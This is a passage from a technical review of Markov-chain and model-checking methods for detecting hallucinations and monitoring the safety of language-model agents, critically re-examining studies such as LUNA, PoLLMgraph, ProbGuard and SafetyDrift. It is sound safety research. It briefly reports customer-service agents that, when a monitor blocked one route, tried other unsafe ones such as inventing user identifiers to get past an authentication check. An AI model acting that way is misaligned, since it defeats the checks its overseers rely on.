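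The table also has to be complete. Carr and colleagues build the memory updates from recorded transitions, so combinations that never occurred need a default rule, and the product has to include that rule. Hudák and colleagues' imitating network needs no default rule because it computes an entry for every combination of node and observation. If the observations come from a camera, a neural network may still have to classify each image as one of the listed observations. The proof covers that network's mistakes only if the POMDP models them.

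### Language models that receive only the current state

Extraction is unnecessary if the policy has no memory. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) uses language models as such policies. A program writes a prompt containing the rules and the current state, such as a taxi's position and remaining fuel, and the model answers with the name of an action. A parser reads the answer and, if the answer is invalid, can substitute a default action. Fixing the random seed ensures that the same prompt always gets the same answer.

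Like Gross and Spieker's method for policies trained by reinforcement learning, the tool queries the policy in each reachable state and adds only the successors of the chosen action. This produces a DTMC on the environment's states, without grouping them or estimating probabilities. Storm then computes the exact probability of failure for the whole system of prompt, model and parser.

One test was Frozen Lake, a 4 × 4 grid with four holes, on which the agent moves in the intended direction only a third of the time. Four of the five language models fell into a hole with probability 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.18 for a policy trained by reinforcement learning. The language models were small and ran on one local machine, so these figures are weak evidence about current leading models.

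The fifth model, Mistral 7B, had a probability of exactly 0. But its chain contained only four states, and the goal is at least six moves from the start, so this policy can never reach it. A policy that always chose "up" and slid back and forth along the top row would produce the same four states and ten transitions. The safety property is true, but the analyst also has to check the probability of reaching the goal.

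In the taxi task, two of the five models never ran out of fuel. One of those two gave invalid answers in two of its six reachable states, so the default action may partly explain its success.

Querying the language model takes the most time. DeepSeek-R1 with 1.5 billion parameters, which writes out its reasoning before answering, took more than four hours on the 17 states of Frozen Lake. In a later paper, Gross used exact model-checking results to grade language models' answers about which actions are best and which states are dangerous. A reasoning model passed 85% of the tests, while a model with one billion parameters did worse than random guessing.

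The chain is exact only for the seed that Gross and colleagues fixed. If the deployed model samples its answers, the tool needs the probability of each action in every state, which the software they used to run the models did not provide. The method also requires a prompt that omits earlier moves. If the prompt included a transcript of them, two visits to the same square would usually produce different prompts, and the chain would grow into a tree with a branch for every history. Most language-model agents keep such a transcript and work in environments for which nobody has written an MDP.

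## Detecting hallucinated and unsafe text from hidden-state transitions

Nobody can write an MDP for open-ended conversation either, so researchers working with free text have gone back to fitting Markov chains to recorded hidden vectors. They mostly use these chains as detectors that score how likely a language model's text is to be unsafe or to contain a hallucination, which is a fluent statement that is false or unsupported.

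The analyst turns each text into a trace of abstract states, much as Du and colleagues did with speech recordings. The trace uses one hidden vector per token. The analyst then counts transitions or fits an HMM, and uses texts with known labels, such as "true" and "false", to score each state or transition. To judge a new text, the analyst combines the scores along its trace.

With a transformer, the Markov property may not hold even before clustering. A recurrent network's hidden vector contains everything the network carries forward from earlier tokens. A transformer's vector for one token does not, because the model also attends to all the earlier tokens when it computes the next vector. The final layer's vector determines the probabilities of the next token, but two texts with the same final vector can still lead to different predictions for later tokens.

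### How LUNA scores a text

The 32 layers of Llama-7b together produce 131,072 numbers per token. For their LUNA framework, Song and colleagues kept 3 to 10 principal components when they used a grid and 512 to 2,048 when they used 200 to 600 clusters.

LUNA uses different scores to detect false answers and unusual inputs. For false answers, it scores each state by the average truthfulness of the training answers that pass through it, then scores a new answer by averaging over the states in its trace. When a model answered that water vapor is denser than air, the word "denser" was mapped to a state with a score of 0.01, and the whole answer scored 0.04. This calculation uses no transition probabilities, so a table of clusters and their scores would give the same result as the chain.

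For unusual and adversarial inputs, the score is the average probability that a chain fitted to normal text gives to the transitions in the trace. The unusual inputs were film-review sentences rewritten in other styles, such as Shakespearean English, and the adversarial inputs contained small word changes. Song and colleagues also tested answers to TruthfulQA and two kinds of programming task. They measured detection by the area under the curve (AUC), which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

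| Task | Language model | Mean AUC | Best AUC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rewritten sentences | Alpaca-7b | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| Rewritten sentences | Llama2-7b | 0.63 | 0.85 |
| Adversarial inputs | Alpaca-7b | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| Adversarial inputs | Llama2-7b | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| False answers, TruthfulQA | Alpaca-7b | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| False answers, TruthfulQA | Llama2-7b | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Faulty code, HumanEval | CodeLlama-13b | 0.69 | 0.90 |
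| Faulty code, MBPP | CodeLlama-13b | 0.67 | 0.73 |

Both columns make the method look better than it is. The means exclude settings that failed to separate normal from abnormal text at the 5% significance level, and only 20% to 64% of the 180 settings passed, depending on the task. The best figures are the highest of many attempts, so they are partly due to luck, especially on HumanEval, which has only 164 problems.

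For adversarial inputs, the five best settings on both models were all grids, some with 10 billion cells or more. Grids that fine have far more cells than the training data has tokens, so the average transition probability probably measures little more than whether the text repeats transitions from the training data. As with DeepStellar, that can be enough to spot strange inputs even if the chain's probabilities are wrong.

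### PoLLMgraph and its hidden Markov model

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Polling Hallucinations in Large Language Models via State Transition Dynamics*, reported much better detection of false answers with a similar construction, which they call PoLLMgraph. By default it keeps 1,024 principal components and uses 250 abstract states. Its Markov version fits one chain to hallucinated answers and another to truthful ones, and compares how probable each makes the new trace:

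Pr(y | o₁…oₙ) ∝ Pr(y) Pr(o₁ | y) ∏ₜ₌₂ Pr(oₜ | oₜ₋₁, y)

Here oₜ is the abstract state of the t-th token, and y is 1 for a hallucination and 0 otherwise. The other version uses an HMM with 100 hidden states. Zhu and colleagues compared both versions against probes, small classifiers that read the hidden vector of the answer's last token. The ranges below cover four language models with 13 billion parameters. HaluEval is a benchmark of questions with truthful and hallucinated answers.

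| Detector | AUC, TruthfulQA | AUC, HaluEval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uncertainty of the next-token probabilities | 0.52–0.54 | 0.55–0.58 |
| Consistency of repeated answers | 0.60–0.65 | 0.62–0.67 |
| Hidden-state probes | 0.59–0.67 | 0.55–0.65 |
| Markov model, grid | 0.64–0.69 | 0.62–0.69 |
| Markov model, Gaussian mixture | 0.71–0.73 | 0.62–0.68 |
| HMM, grid or mixture | 0.83–0.88 | 0.71–0.75 |

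They attribute the lead over the probes to the information in the state transitions. Their own equations make this doubtful for the HMM, which has the best results. The full HMM score would be

Pr(y | o₁…oₙ) ∝ Pr(y) Σ Pr(s₀ | y) ∏ₜ Pr(sₜ | sₜ₋₁, y) Pr(oₜ | sₜ, y),

where the sum runs over all sequences of hidden states. To make a prediction, however, Zhu and colleagues replace the transition term Pr(sₜ | sₜ₋₁, y) with Pr(sₜ | y), which ignores the previous state, and Pr(oₜ | sₜ, y) with Pr(oₜ | sₜ). The sum then splits into a separate sum for each token, and the score becomes

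Pr(y) ∏ₜ q(oₜ | y), where q(o | y) = Σₛ Pr(s | y) Pr(o | s).

q(o | y) is a smoothed estimate of how often cluster o occurs in answers of class y. Since the order of multiplication doesn't matter, shuffling the trace leaves the score unchanged. Suppose cluster A has frequency 0.6 in hallucinated answers and 0.4 in truthful ones, and cluster B has the reverse. The traces AAB, ABA and BAA then all score 0.144 for hallucinated and 0.096 for truthful, a ratio of 1.5 to 1. This is the naive Bayes method used in early spam filters, with clusters in place of words.

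Transitions still matter indirectly. The algorithm that fits the HMM uses the order of the clusters to group them into hidden states, and a second algorithm uses that order to assign hidden states to the labeled answers before counting. But pooling clusters through hidden states would help even if the order carried no information, because a cluster that never occurs in the truthful training answers can still get a sensible probability from its hidden states. Zhu and colleagues obtained an AUC of 0.85 from the HMM with just 82 labeled answers. The Markov version doesn't pool clusters. With 250 clusters, it has 62,250 free transition probabilities per class, while 82 answers would contain only 2,378 transitions if each were 30 tokens long.

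The additional experiments vary the number of clusters, the clustering method, the number of principal components and the amount of labeled data, but none removes the transitions. One could shuffle the tokens of every answer before fitting the HMM and see whether the AUC stays near 0.85. The experiments also need a probe that uses every token as a control, because PoLLMgraph uses the whole answer while the existing probes use only its end. The Markov version uses order when it scores a text, so its smaller lead is better evidence for transitions, but it also has the advantage of using every token.

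On Alpaca, the probes' scores rose from 0.65–0.67 with 10% of the labeled data to 0.77–0.84 with 75%, while the HMM's rose from 0.85 to 0.89. PoLLMgraph's main practical advantage may therefore be that it needs few labeled examples, which helps when people have to check every answer by hand.

Some of the detector's errors suggest that it responds to unusual wording as well as to falsehood. It flagged true answers about Napoleon's height and eating watermelon seeds, but not the false statement that Barack Obama was born in Kenya.

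The models in the LUNA and PoLLMgraph tables date from 2023, so neither study shows how well the method works on current leading models. For closed models, only the developer has access to the hidden vectors.

### What the output already reveals

Hidden vectors are harder to obtain than text and token probabilities, so they are worth using only if they add information. *Online Safety Analysis for LLMs* (Xie, Song and colleagues, 2024) compared eight detection methods on eight language models. None of the methods is a Markov model, but two use hidden vectors. One records the range of each neuron's values on safe text and raises an alarm when a value falls outside that range. The other clusters the vectors from safe text and measures the distance from a new vector to the nearest cluster center.

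On TruthfulQA, the average entropy of the next-token distribution, which measures how evenly probability is spread over possible next tokens, had the highest AUC of the methods tested. Its average of 0.76 across four models is far above the 0.52 to 0.54 that Zhu and colleagues reported for their own implementation of an entropy baseline. The studies used models of different sizes and generated answers differently, so the numbers are not directly comparable, but the gap suggests that PoLLMgraph was compared with a weak output-based baseline.

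The hidden-vector methods had mixed results. The range method caught many unsafe answers but raised so many false alarms that its AUC on TruthfulQA was 0.40 for LLaMA and 0.30 for Alpaca, worse than guessing. The distance method was the best detector of toxic text for LLaMA and LLaMA2, with AUCs of 0.75 and 0.77, but it took more than a second per text, while computing the average entropy took about 15 microseconds. Xie and colleagues also included a detector that raises alarms at random. It scored 0.59 on one set of TruthfulQA answers, so small differences between methods in this benchmark are weak evidence that one is better.

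Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, first built a strong detector from the answer, its format, the full text, the prompt, the token probabilities and the agreement among repeated answers. They then added a score from a hidden vector and measured how much the detector's performance changed. In one task, models had to recall the catalog identifiers of hacking techniques and software weaknesses, and an answer counted as an error if it contained an identifier that doesn't exist. The other task was a multiple-choice test on cybersecurity.

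| Task | Language model | Output information | Hidden vector | Both | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Identifiers | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.9889 | 0.9438 | 0.9905 | 0.0016 |
| Identifiers | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.9712 | 0.9148 | 0.9752 | 0.0040 |
| Multiple choice | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.8221 | 0.8292 | 0.8498 | 0.0277 |
| Multiple choice | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.7689 | 0.7916 | 0.8075 | 0.0387 |

The hidden vector alone was a better detector on the identifier task than on the multiple-choice test, but adding it to the output information helped much less on the identifier task because detection from the output information was already nearly perfect. For Qwen, the identifier alone gave an AUC of 0.98. A better method of reading the hidden vectors, which turned each identifier into a separate statement, raised Qwen's gain from adding them to only 0.0043.

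Each of the four gains in the table closes between 14% and 17% of the gap between the baseline's AUC and a perfect AUC of 1. Hidden vectors therefore carry extra information about errors, in roughly the same proportion on both tasks. The gain also depends on how much the baseline includes. When Li and colleagues left the full response out of the baseline for Llama's multiple-choice answers, the apparent gain rose from 0.0387 to 0.0596.

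Li and colleagues used one vector per answer and no Markov chain, so their result doesn't rule out a larger contribution from transitions. Their design would be a good way to test for one. An analyst could add PoLLMgraph's score to the same baseline, then replace that score with an order-free version and check whether detection gets worse.

### New kinds of text and other models

A detector also has to work on text unlike its training examples. When Zhu and colleagues trained PoLLMgraph on HaluEval and tested it on TruthfulQA, the HMM's AUC on Alpaca and Llama2 fell from 0.85–0.88 to 0.74–0.77, while that of the Markov model with mixture clusters fell only from 0.73 to 0.71–0.72. The HMM's lead shrank from at least 0.12 to between 0.03 and 0.06, so most of it depended on having labeled answers to the same kind of question.

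Later detectors that follow the whole path of hidden vectors have the same problem, sometimes more severely. In *Where Does Reasoning Break?*, Alvarez and Baheri (2026) looked for the first wrong step in a model's written reasoning. They averaged the hidden vectors within each step and trained a bidirectional recurrent network on the resulting sequence to score every step.

When Alvarez and Baheri trained and tested the network on the same language model, its AUC was about 0.94. When they tested it on a different language model, its AUC was between 0.33 and 0.59. This drop is not very surprising, since the coordinates of one model's hidden space need not mean anything in another's. A developer could retrain the detector for each model. The failure on new datasets is more serious, because a developer can't label examples of every kind of text that users will ask for. When Alvarez and Baheri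 trained on three datasets and tested on a fourth, the AUC was between 0.51 and 0.63, and on one of the four the detector found the first error in only 10% of cases.

On familiar data, the network beat a linear probe on single steps by 0.07 to 0.10. This doesn't establish that the path itself matters, because Alvarez and Baheri count every step after the first error as wrong. A network that takes the whole sequence as input can detect one bad step and mark every later step wrong, while the probe classifies each step separately.

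They also describe a version that transfers well between language models, with an AUC above 0.90 throughout. It measures each step's distance from the average of the correct steps in the same text, so it needs labels at test time showing which steps are correct. They present it as a diagnostic rather than a usable detector. Even as a diagnostic, its results may be too optimistic, because a vector that contributes to an average tends to lie closer to it than one left out. Some difference would therefore appear even if the labels were random.

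### Chains over reasoning steps

Reasoning steps suit a finite model because they are far fewer than tokens and people can read them. Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, built a five-state Markov chain from such steps. They represented each step by 64 numbers computed from its hidden vectors, clustered the steps with k-means and counted the transitions between clusters. They then read the steps in each cluster and gave each a name such as "problem framing", "option analysis" or "answer synthesis". The diagrams for three small language models show most traces following a few common routes through the clusters.

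The way they computed the 64 numbers could produce such routes by itself. For each step, they form a matrix XᵀX, where the rows of X are the step's token vectors, and add it to the total from all earlier steps. The 64 numbers are the largest eigenvalues of this running total. Adding XᵀX never lowers an eigenvalue, so none of the 64 numbers can fall as the text gets longer. If every step contributed about the same matrix, the numbers would grow roughly in proportion to the number of steps. K-means would then divide the text into early, middle and late stretches, and the transitions would look like an orderly progression even though the reasoning had not changed.

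The cluster names don't establish that the clusters are stages of reasoning. In Llama's answers to questions about social situations, "answer synthesis" is third of the five clusters by average position and "scenario description" is fourth, an odd order for stages of reasoning. Yu and colleagues could check whether the same routes appear when they cluster each step's own matrix instead of the running total.

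Clusters that track position also violate the Markov property. If a cluster always covers four consecutive steps, the probability of leaving it is 0 after each of the first three steps and 1 after the fourth, but a fitted chain would give 0.25 every time. Harrasse and colleagues did test their sentence-level regimes against two-step transitions, although their labeling method made a positive result more likely.

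A step can be sound in itself and still rest on an earlier mistake. *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) therefore gives each step two labels, one for whether it introduces an error and one for whether the reasoning up to that point has gone wrong. In the Llama traces, 39% of steps introduced an error, but the reasoning had gone wrong at 59% of steps. A chain whose states record only whether the current step introduces an error would not show whether the reasoning had already gone wrong.

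Lu and colleagues trained probes to detect reasoning steps that introduce errors, with AUCs between 0.87 and 0.93 for three language models. For Llama, the AUC fell from about 0.89 in the first third of the reasoning to 0.82 in the last. They suggest that new errors become harder to distinguish as context accumulates. At each step, they separately estimate whether the reasoning has gone wrong, using the hidden vector and the error score. They don't fit transition probabilities, so their results don't support a Markov model of how errors spread.

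### Scoring a text and predicting one

A monitor meant to stop unsafe text has to act before the text is complete. Xie and colleagues asked people to judge unsafe outputs from their beginnings. People recognized 88% of the false TruthfulQA answers and 71% of the toxic texts from the first quarter, so a classifier that reads the partial text may be enough in these cases. They recognized only 8% of the faulty programs from the first quarter and 15% from the first three quarters, so an early warning for these would have to predict what the model will write next.

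Suppose that 10% of a model's tokens fall in a cluster that corresponds to revealing private data. If those tokens occur independently, a 20-token output has an 88% chance of containing at least one (1 − 0.9²⁰). If they instead come in runs averaging ten tokens, the model enters the cluster with probability 1/90 at each token outside it. The output then has a 27% chance of containing at least one such token (1 − 0.9 × (89/90)¹⁹). The cluster's frequency is the same in both cases, so a detector that uses only frequencies, as PoLLMgraph's HMM does when it scores a text, would give both models' tokens the same average score.

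A chain may also predict the next abstract state very well but be useless as a detector, if true and false answers pass through the same states in the same way. The AUC therefore doesn't measure fidelity. To predict unsafe text, an analyst still needs the time-to-event check described earlier, starting from partial texts.

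## Checking the safety of language-model agents from abstracted traces

An agent's log is easier to reduce to a few states than free text is. Most steps are tool calls with visible results, and the harm to prevent is often a definite event, such as sending a confidential file to a stranger. Several groups have therefore fitted Markov models to agent traces and used them as monitors that estimate, while an agent is running, how likely the run is to become unsafe.

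### ProbGuard and the unattended stove

*ProbGuard* is the most complete of these monitors. In its running example, a household agent must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. The rule is expressed as three predicates: whether the stove is on, whether the agent is in the kitchen, and whether its time away has reached the limit. These give eight combinations of truth values, and the analyst removes any that make no sense. In the unsafe state, the stove is on, the agent is out of the kitchen, and its time away has reached the limit.

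The analyst also lists the valid transitions between the remaining states, and ProbGuard estimates their probabilities from recorded runs using Laplace smoothing with α = 1. Smoothing changes the estimates little when data are plentiful. For example, if the state with the agent in the kitchen and the stove off has three valid successors, smoothing raises the estimated probability of turning on the stove from 31/184 to 32/187, or from 16.8% to 17.1%.

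PRISM evaluates the query P=? [G !unsafe] from the agent's current abstract state. The result, P_safe, is the probability that the run never reaches the unsafe state. The monitor intervenes when P_safe falls below a threshold θ, so a higher θ makes it stricter. In the example, the agent is about to leave the kitchen with the stove on. P_safe is 0.86 and θ is 0.9, so the monitor intervenes.

It can halt the run or re-prompt the agent. Re-prompting adds an alert to the agent's prompt containing the safety rule, the current abstract state, and the risky transition with its probability. The agent then chooses its next action and may ignore the alert.

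Since the chain stays fixed during a run, ProbGuard can compute P_safe for every abstract state beforehand and look up the value at each decision. For a chain of 32 states, this reduces the delay per decision from about 430 milliseconds to less than 50.

### Results with a household agent

The household tests used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, on simulated tasks from SafeAgentBench. The last two columns below are calculated from the reported rates.

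| Intervention | θ | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks | Unsafe runs avoided | Completions lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 40.63% | 59.38% | – | – |
| Halting | 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% | 28% | 18% |
| Halting | 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% | 47% | 31% |
| Halting | 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% | 87% | 66% |
| Halting | 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% | 94% | 82% |
| Re-prompting | 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% | 65% | 20% |

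A monitor that halted runs at random would lower the unsafe and completion rates by the same proportion. The strictest halting monitor avoided 94% of the unsafe runs, but it also lost 82% of the completions, so most of its effect came from stopping almost every run. The two rates without a monitor add up to 100%, which suggests that every run counted as either unsafe or completed. If so, the four halting results are points on a detection curve, and the area under it is about 0.63. The chain separates unsafe runs from safe ones, but not very well.

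Re-prompting has a much better balance. It is unclear how much of this is due to the Markov chain, because the alert also reminds the agent of the rule it is about to break. A useful control would give the same reminder at fixed intervals or put the rule in the prompt from the start, but *ProbGuard* doesn't include one. The paper compares ProbGuard with AgentSpec, a monitor that checks each action against hand-written rules, but only on token use, where ProbGuard used 12% fewer tokens. According to Dantas and colleagues, AgentSpec eliminated every hazardous action in its own tests on embodied agents, so its unsafe rate on these household tasks would have been more important to report.

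Task completion and safety also need to be measured together. Dantas and colleagues describe a study of customer-service agents in which a monitor blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. When the monitor blocked one route, the agents tried other unsafe ones, such as inventing user identifiers to get past an authentication check. A chain fitted to runs without a monitor does not include these workarounds.

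### Driving tests and false alarms

The driving tests used Apollo, an autonomous driving system that combines neural networks with hand-written control logic and contains no language model. They show that the method works on any system with observable states, but they aren't evidence about language-model agents.

Traffic rules often set a deadline. One rule in the tests requires the car to stop within ten seconds of meeting a yellow light at a stop line. To track the deadline, ProbGuard adds a countdown to the state. The countdown starts when the light turns yellow and drops by one at each control cycle. If it reaches zero before the car stops, the car has violated the rule. The model checker analyzes the product of the countdown and the chain, much as it analyzes the product of a memory controller and its environment.

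At θ = 0.3, ProbGuard gave no false alarms on safe traces, and its warnings came between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds before the violation. In three of the seven scenarios, the warning came less than a second ahead. The longest warning, 38.66 seconds, required θ = 0.7, which also flagged every safe scenario. At θ = 0.5, the monitor flagged 75% of them. Only the results at θ = 0.3 are informative, because a monitor that sounded an alarm at the start of every drive would give even longer warnings.

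Even the 15.84-second warning may reflect little prediction. It concerned the yellow-light rule, whose countdown lasts ten seconds, so the alarm came before the countdown began. Each chain came from 30 runs of one scenario, and the scenarios were chosen because they lead to violations. The chain may therefore reflect only that its scenario usually ends in a violation. A stronger test would use safe and unsafe runs of the same scenario and check whether the alarm distinguishes them.

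*ProbGuard* calls its probabilities well calibrated but does not compare predicted rates with observed ones. In a left-turn scenario, the chain gives a slow car a 47% risk of collision, which rises to 57% when another road user with priority is ahead. If the probabilities are well calibrated, about 57% of runs from the second state end in a collision.

### Thirty traces and a missing clock

Both sets of tests used 30 traces per task or scenario. For an error of at most 0.1 with 95% confidence, ProbGuard's bounds require between 185 and 1,016 traces in the driving tests and between 530 and 100,000 in the household tests. The household figures are higher because they cover every CTL property and include smoothing. A guarantee for every CTL property was not achievable for driving, where the car stays in the same abstract state more than 99.9% of the time. *ProbGuard* acknowledges that it used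 too few traces to meet the bounds and presents the results as evidence that the monitor is useful in practice, not as certification.

The shortfall matters because small differences in P_safe can change the monitor's decision. If the true P_safe at the start of a task is 0.86, the share of safe runs among 30 will lie between about 0.74 and 0.98 in 95% of cases, so the estimate could easily fall on the wrong side of a 0.9 threshold. Estimates are even less reliable for states that occur in only a few runs, where smoothing alone can trigger the alarm. Suppose a state has four valid successors, one of them unsafe, and the traces contain five departures from it, all to safe states. Smoothing gives the unsafe move a probability of 1/9, so P_safe is at most 0.89 and the strictest monitor intervenes.

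Collecting more traces would not fix a poor choice of predicates. *ProbGuard* lists the Markov assumption as a main threat to its validity, because a coarse abstraction can leave out delayed effects.

The stove example has this problem because the third predicate records only whether the ten minutes are up. An agent that left one minute ago and an agent that left nine minutes ago are in the same abstract state. Suppose half of the agent's trips last three minutes and half last at least ten. For every two trips, the traces then contain 13 one-minute steps from the state "stove on, agent away, time not up", of which one returns to the kitchen and one moves to the unsafe state. The fitted chain gives each of those two moves a probability of 1/13 per minute, so its estimate of the chance that the current trip ends in the unsafe state is always 50%. The actual chance is 50% for the first three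 minutes and 100% after that. A monitor with θ = 0.7 warns as soon as the agent leaves, and one with θ = 0.3 never warns about this trip. Neither responds to the agent's failure to return after three minutes, which is when the risk changes. A counter like the one in the driving tests would solve this by adding one state per minute, but only because the analyst knows that time away matters.

### Learning the model during operation

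ProbGuard fits its chain before deployment. Koohestani (2025) instead proposed AgentGuard, which sits between the agent and its tools and learns a model while the agent works. A developer lists the states, actions and properties in a configuration file, and the agent's program reports each transition as it happens. A background process updates the counts, passes the model to Storm and can raise an alarm when a result crosses a limit.

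The model is an MDP whose actions are tool calls. After the agent runs a test suite, for example, the tests may pass, fail or time out, and the counts give a probability for each outcome. The model doesn't specify which tool the agent chooses, so Storm computes the best or worst result over all possible choices.

Koohestani illustrates the idea with RepairAgent, a bug-fixing agent with 14 tools. After forming a hypothesis about a bug, the agent searches the code base 75% of the time and looks for similar function calls 25% of the time. An MDP that leaves the agent's choices open does not include these percentages. AgentGuard is a proof of concept with no measured safety results, and Koohestani names its hand-written state list as a limitation.

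*TriCEGAR* (Koohestani, Görpelioğlu and colleagues, 2026) replaced that list with a decision tree learned from traces. At every tool call, the system records selected variables, such as the number of files written or whether the tests have passed. The tree sorts these records by yes-or-no questions, and each leaf is an abstract state. At each branch, the algorithm chooses the question with the greatest information gain about the next tool call.

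Suppose half of 100 records precede a commit and half precede a test run, so there is one bit of uncertainty about the next action. The question "have the tests passed?" might split the records into two groups of 50, with 45 preceding a commit in one group and 5 in the other. The remaining uncertainty is 0.47 bits, so the split reduces uncertainty by 0.53 bits. If no other question reduces it more, this one becomes the first branch.

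This criterion can merge states that a safety analyst needs to separate. Suppose an agent always emails its summary, whether or not the summary contains private data. Splitting on whether it contains private data then yields no gain, so the tree puts safe and unsafe emails in the same leaf. The design also allows the tree to sort records by whether the run later violates the property, which would avoid this problem if the traces contain enough labeled violations.

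A refinement loop was meant to correct bad merges. When Storm finds a path to failure, TriCEGAR looks for that path in the recorded traces. If the path is absent, TriCEGAR treats it as an artifact of the abstraction and splits the state responsible. Vinzent and colleagues made a similar check for neural policies, but their solver searched the environment's full description. TriCEGAR searches only its log, so it could remove a real danger from the model because it has not happened yet. Koohestani and colleagues described the probabilistic refinement loop as ongoing work.

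They tested the rest of the system on 1,000 traces of randomized file operations and another 1,000 with planted anomalies, such as very long runs or too many writes for the number of reads. It detected both kinds but raised many false alarms about the balance of reads and writes. Randomized operations lack the structure of an agent pursuing a task, so these results are weak evidence of how well the learned states would work for such an agent.

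### When the lowest failure probability is a poor warning

TriCEGAR can warn the user when Pmin(failure), the lowest probability of failure over all ways of choosing tools, exceeds a limit. The agent follows one particular way of choosing tools, so if the model is right, its risk is at least Pmin and may be far higher. A warning based on Pmin is therefore the opposite of cautious, since the agent's risk can exceed the limit without triggering it. Koohestani and colleagues nevertheless call such bounds conservative risk indicators.

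The earlier agent, which can take a normal or a cautious action, has a risk between 5% and 20%, so its Pmin is 5%. If the limit is 10%, a monitor based on Pmin raises no alarm even if the agent never takes the cautious action. It raises one only when no choice of tools could keep the risk below the limit, which may be too late to be useful.

Harmless tools make Pmin an even poorer measure of safety. If the agent can reread the same file forever without changing anything, it can avoid failure by doing so, and Pmin is zero however recklessly the agent actually behaves. Mistral avoided the holes in Frozen Lake in much the same way, by never getting near the goal. The highest probability of success is also optimistic, because it assumes the best possible choices.

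Pmax(failure), the highest probability of failure, is the cautious bound, and at 20% in the example it would trigger the alarm. Using Pmax can also cause many false alarms, since it is calculated as if the agent always made the worst available choice. For a realistic estimate, the analyst can count how often the agent uses each action in each state and build those frequencies into a DTMC. If the agent acts normally 90% of the time, its risk is about 19%. All three numbers are useful because Pmin shows whether the agent could still avoid failure, the DTMC estimate shows how likely failure is if the agent's habits continue, and Pmax shows how likely failure could become if they change.

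### A risk scale for data leaks

Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026), in *SAFETYDRIFT*, studied violations that build up from individually harmless steps. An agent may read a confidential file, write a summary and email it to an outsider, and a monitor that judges each step separately may approve all three. The state in their model therefore accumulates information across steps, recording the most sensitive data the agent has accessed, the most powerful type of tool it has used and whether its latest action can be undone. Twelve rules assign the 60 possible combinations to five risk levels: safe, mild, elevated, critical and violated. For example, reading a password file raises the level to elevated, and then sending something irreversibly over the network raises it to violated.

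Dhodapkar and Pishori ran Claude Sonnet on 40 simulated office and programming tasks, which produced 357 traces, and fitted a five-state chain to 285 of them. The chain moves directly to the violated state with probability 0.13 per step from the mild state, but only 0.07 from the critical state. This odd order comes from mixing different kinds of task. Mild states occurred mostly in communication tasks, where every run ended in a violation, while critical states occurred in all kinds of task. Dhodapkar and Pishori therefore fitted a separate chain to each task category.

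In the chain for all tasks, the probability of an eventual violation is 1 from every level. Dhodapkar and Pishori attribute this to the design of the states and caution that it applies only to agents that run forever without supervision. The chain has no state for a finished task, so it keeps moving until it reaches the violation level, the only one it cannot leave. If finished runs had their own final state, the fitted probability would be about 52%, the share of recorded runs with a violation.

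The monitor uses the category's chain to compute the probability of a violation within the next few steps. On 72 test traces, it detected 94.7% of violations, with an average warning of 3.7 steps, and raised false alarms on 11.8% of safe runs. A language model that judged each step separately detected 52.6% of violations and raised false alarms on 38.2% of safe runs.

The violation rates by category suggest a much simpler explanation for the monitor's success:

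| Category | Runs with a violation | Runs without |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Research and communication | 100 | 0 |
| Data handling | 80 | 20 |
| System administration | 4 | 86 |
| Code debugging | 2 | 65 |

Dhodapkar and Pishori put a fifth of the traces in the test set and kept the proportions of categories and violations, so the test set should contain about 20 communication runs and 20 data-handling runs, 36 with violations and 4 without. The whole test set has 38 runs with violations and 34 without. A rule that flags every communication and data-handling run, and nothing else, would therefore detect 36 of 38 violations (94.7%) and raise false alarms on 4 of 34 safe runs (11.8%), exactly matching the monitor's scores. The chain may help to time the alarm, but the detection results provide no evidence that it improves on using the task category alone.

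The same explanation weakens their defense of the Markov assumption. A statistical test rejected the first-order property. Accuracy in predicting the next level rose from 75.3% to 81.6% when the model also used the previous level, and to 83.6% when it used the one before that as well. They kept the first-order chain because a second-order monitor had identical detection and false-alarm rates. But if the category determines which runs the monitor flags, the order of the chain could hardly have changed those rates.

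The labels are also a weakness because they mostly depend on which tools the agent called and which files it opened. The system can't check whether the agent removed private details before sending an email, so an agent that reads customer records and sends a properly anonymized summary counts as a violator. This may partly explain why every communication run ended in a violation, since these tasks involve sending information to someone.

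### Tests on public agent traces

Dantas and colleagues found only one probabilistic monitor, ProbGuard, in the 38 studies they reviewed. They gave the evidence for this approach their lowest certainty rating because it covered only two domains. Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automata from Agent Traces*, have since tried a version of ProbGuard on customer-service and programming agents.

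Nobody had written safety predicates for these agents, so Cho and colleagues used the latest activity, such as a tool call or a message to the user, as the abstract state. They ranked activities by how much more often each occurred in failed runs and treated the top few as unsafe. They compared ProbGuard's risk scores with their own classifier, which uses a finite automaton built from the same activities. The numbers are areas under the curve for predicting whether a run fails its task.

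| Traces | ProbGuard, best of 20 settings | Automaton features |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Customer service, telecom | 0.709 | 0.941 |
| Customer service, airline | 0.723 | 0.864 |
| Customer service, retail | 0.566 | 0.779 |
| SWE-agent (programming) | 0.683 | 0.799 |
| SWE-smith (programming) | 0.525 | 0.703 |
| Mean | 0.641 | 0.817 |

This test omits ProbGuard's main component, the hand-made predicates, and evaluates it on task failure instead of safety violations. ProbGuard's scores still overstate its performance, because each is the best of 20 settings.

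Cho and colleagues attribute part of the gap to ProbGuard having too few visits to each state. That can't be the reason, because their automaton also has one state per activity, plus a starting state. The gap more likely arose because their classifier learned from labeled runs and used information that a chain discards, such as message lengths and error rates in each state. The comparison therefore suggests that a monitor should use more than transition probabilities, but it doesn't show that one automaton is better than the other.

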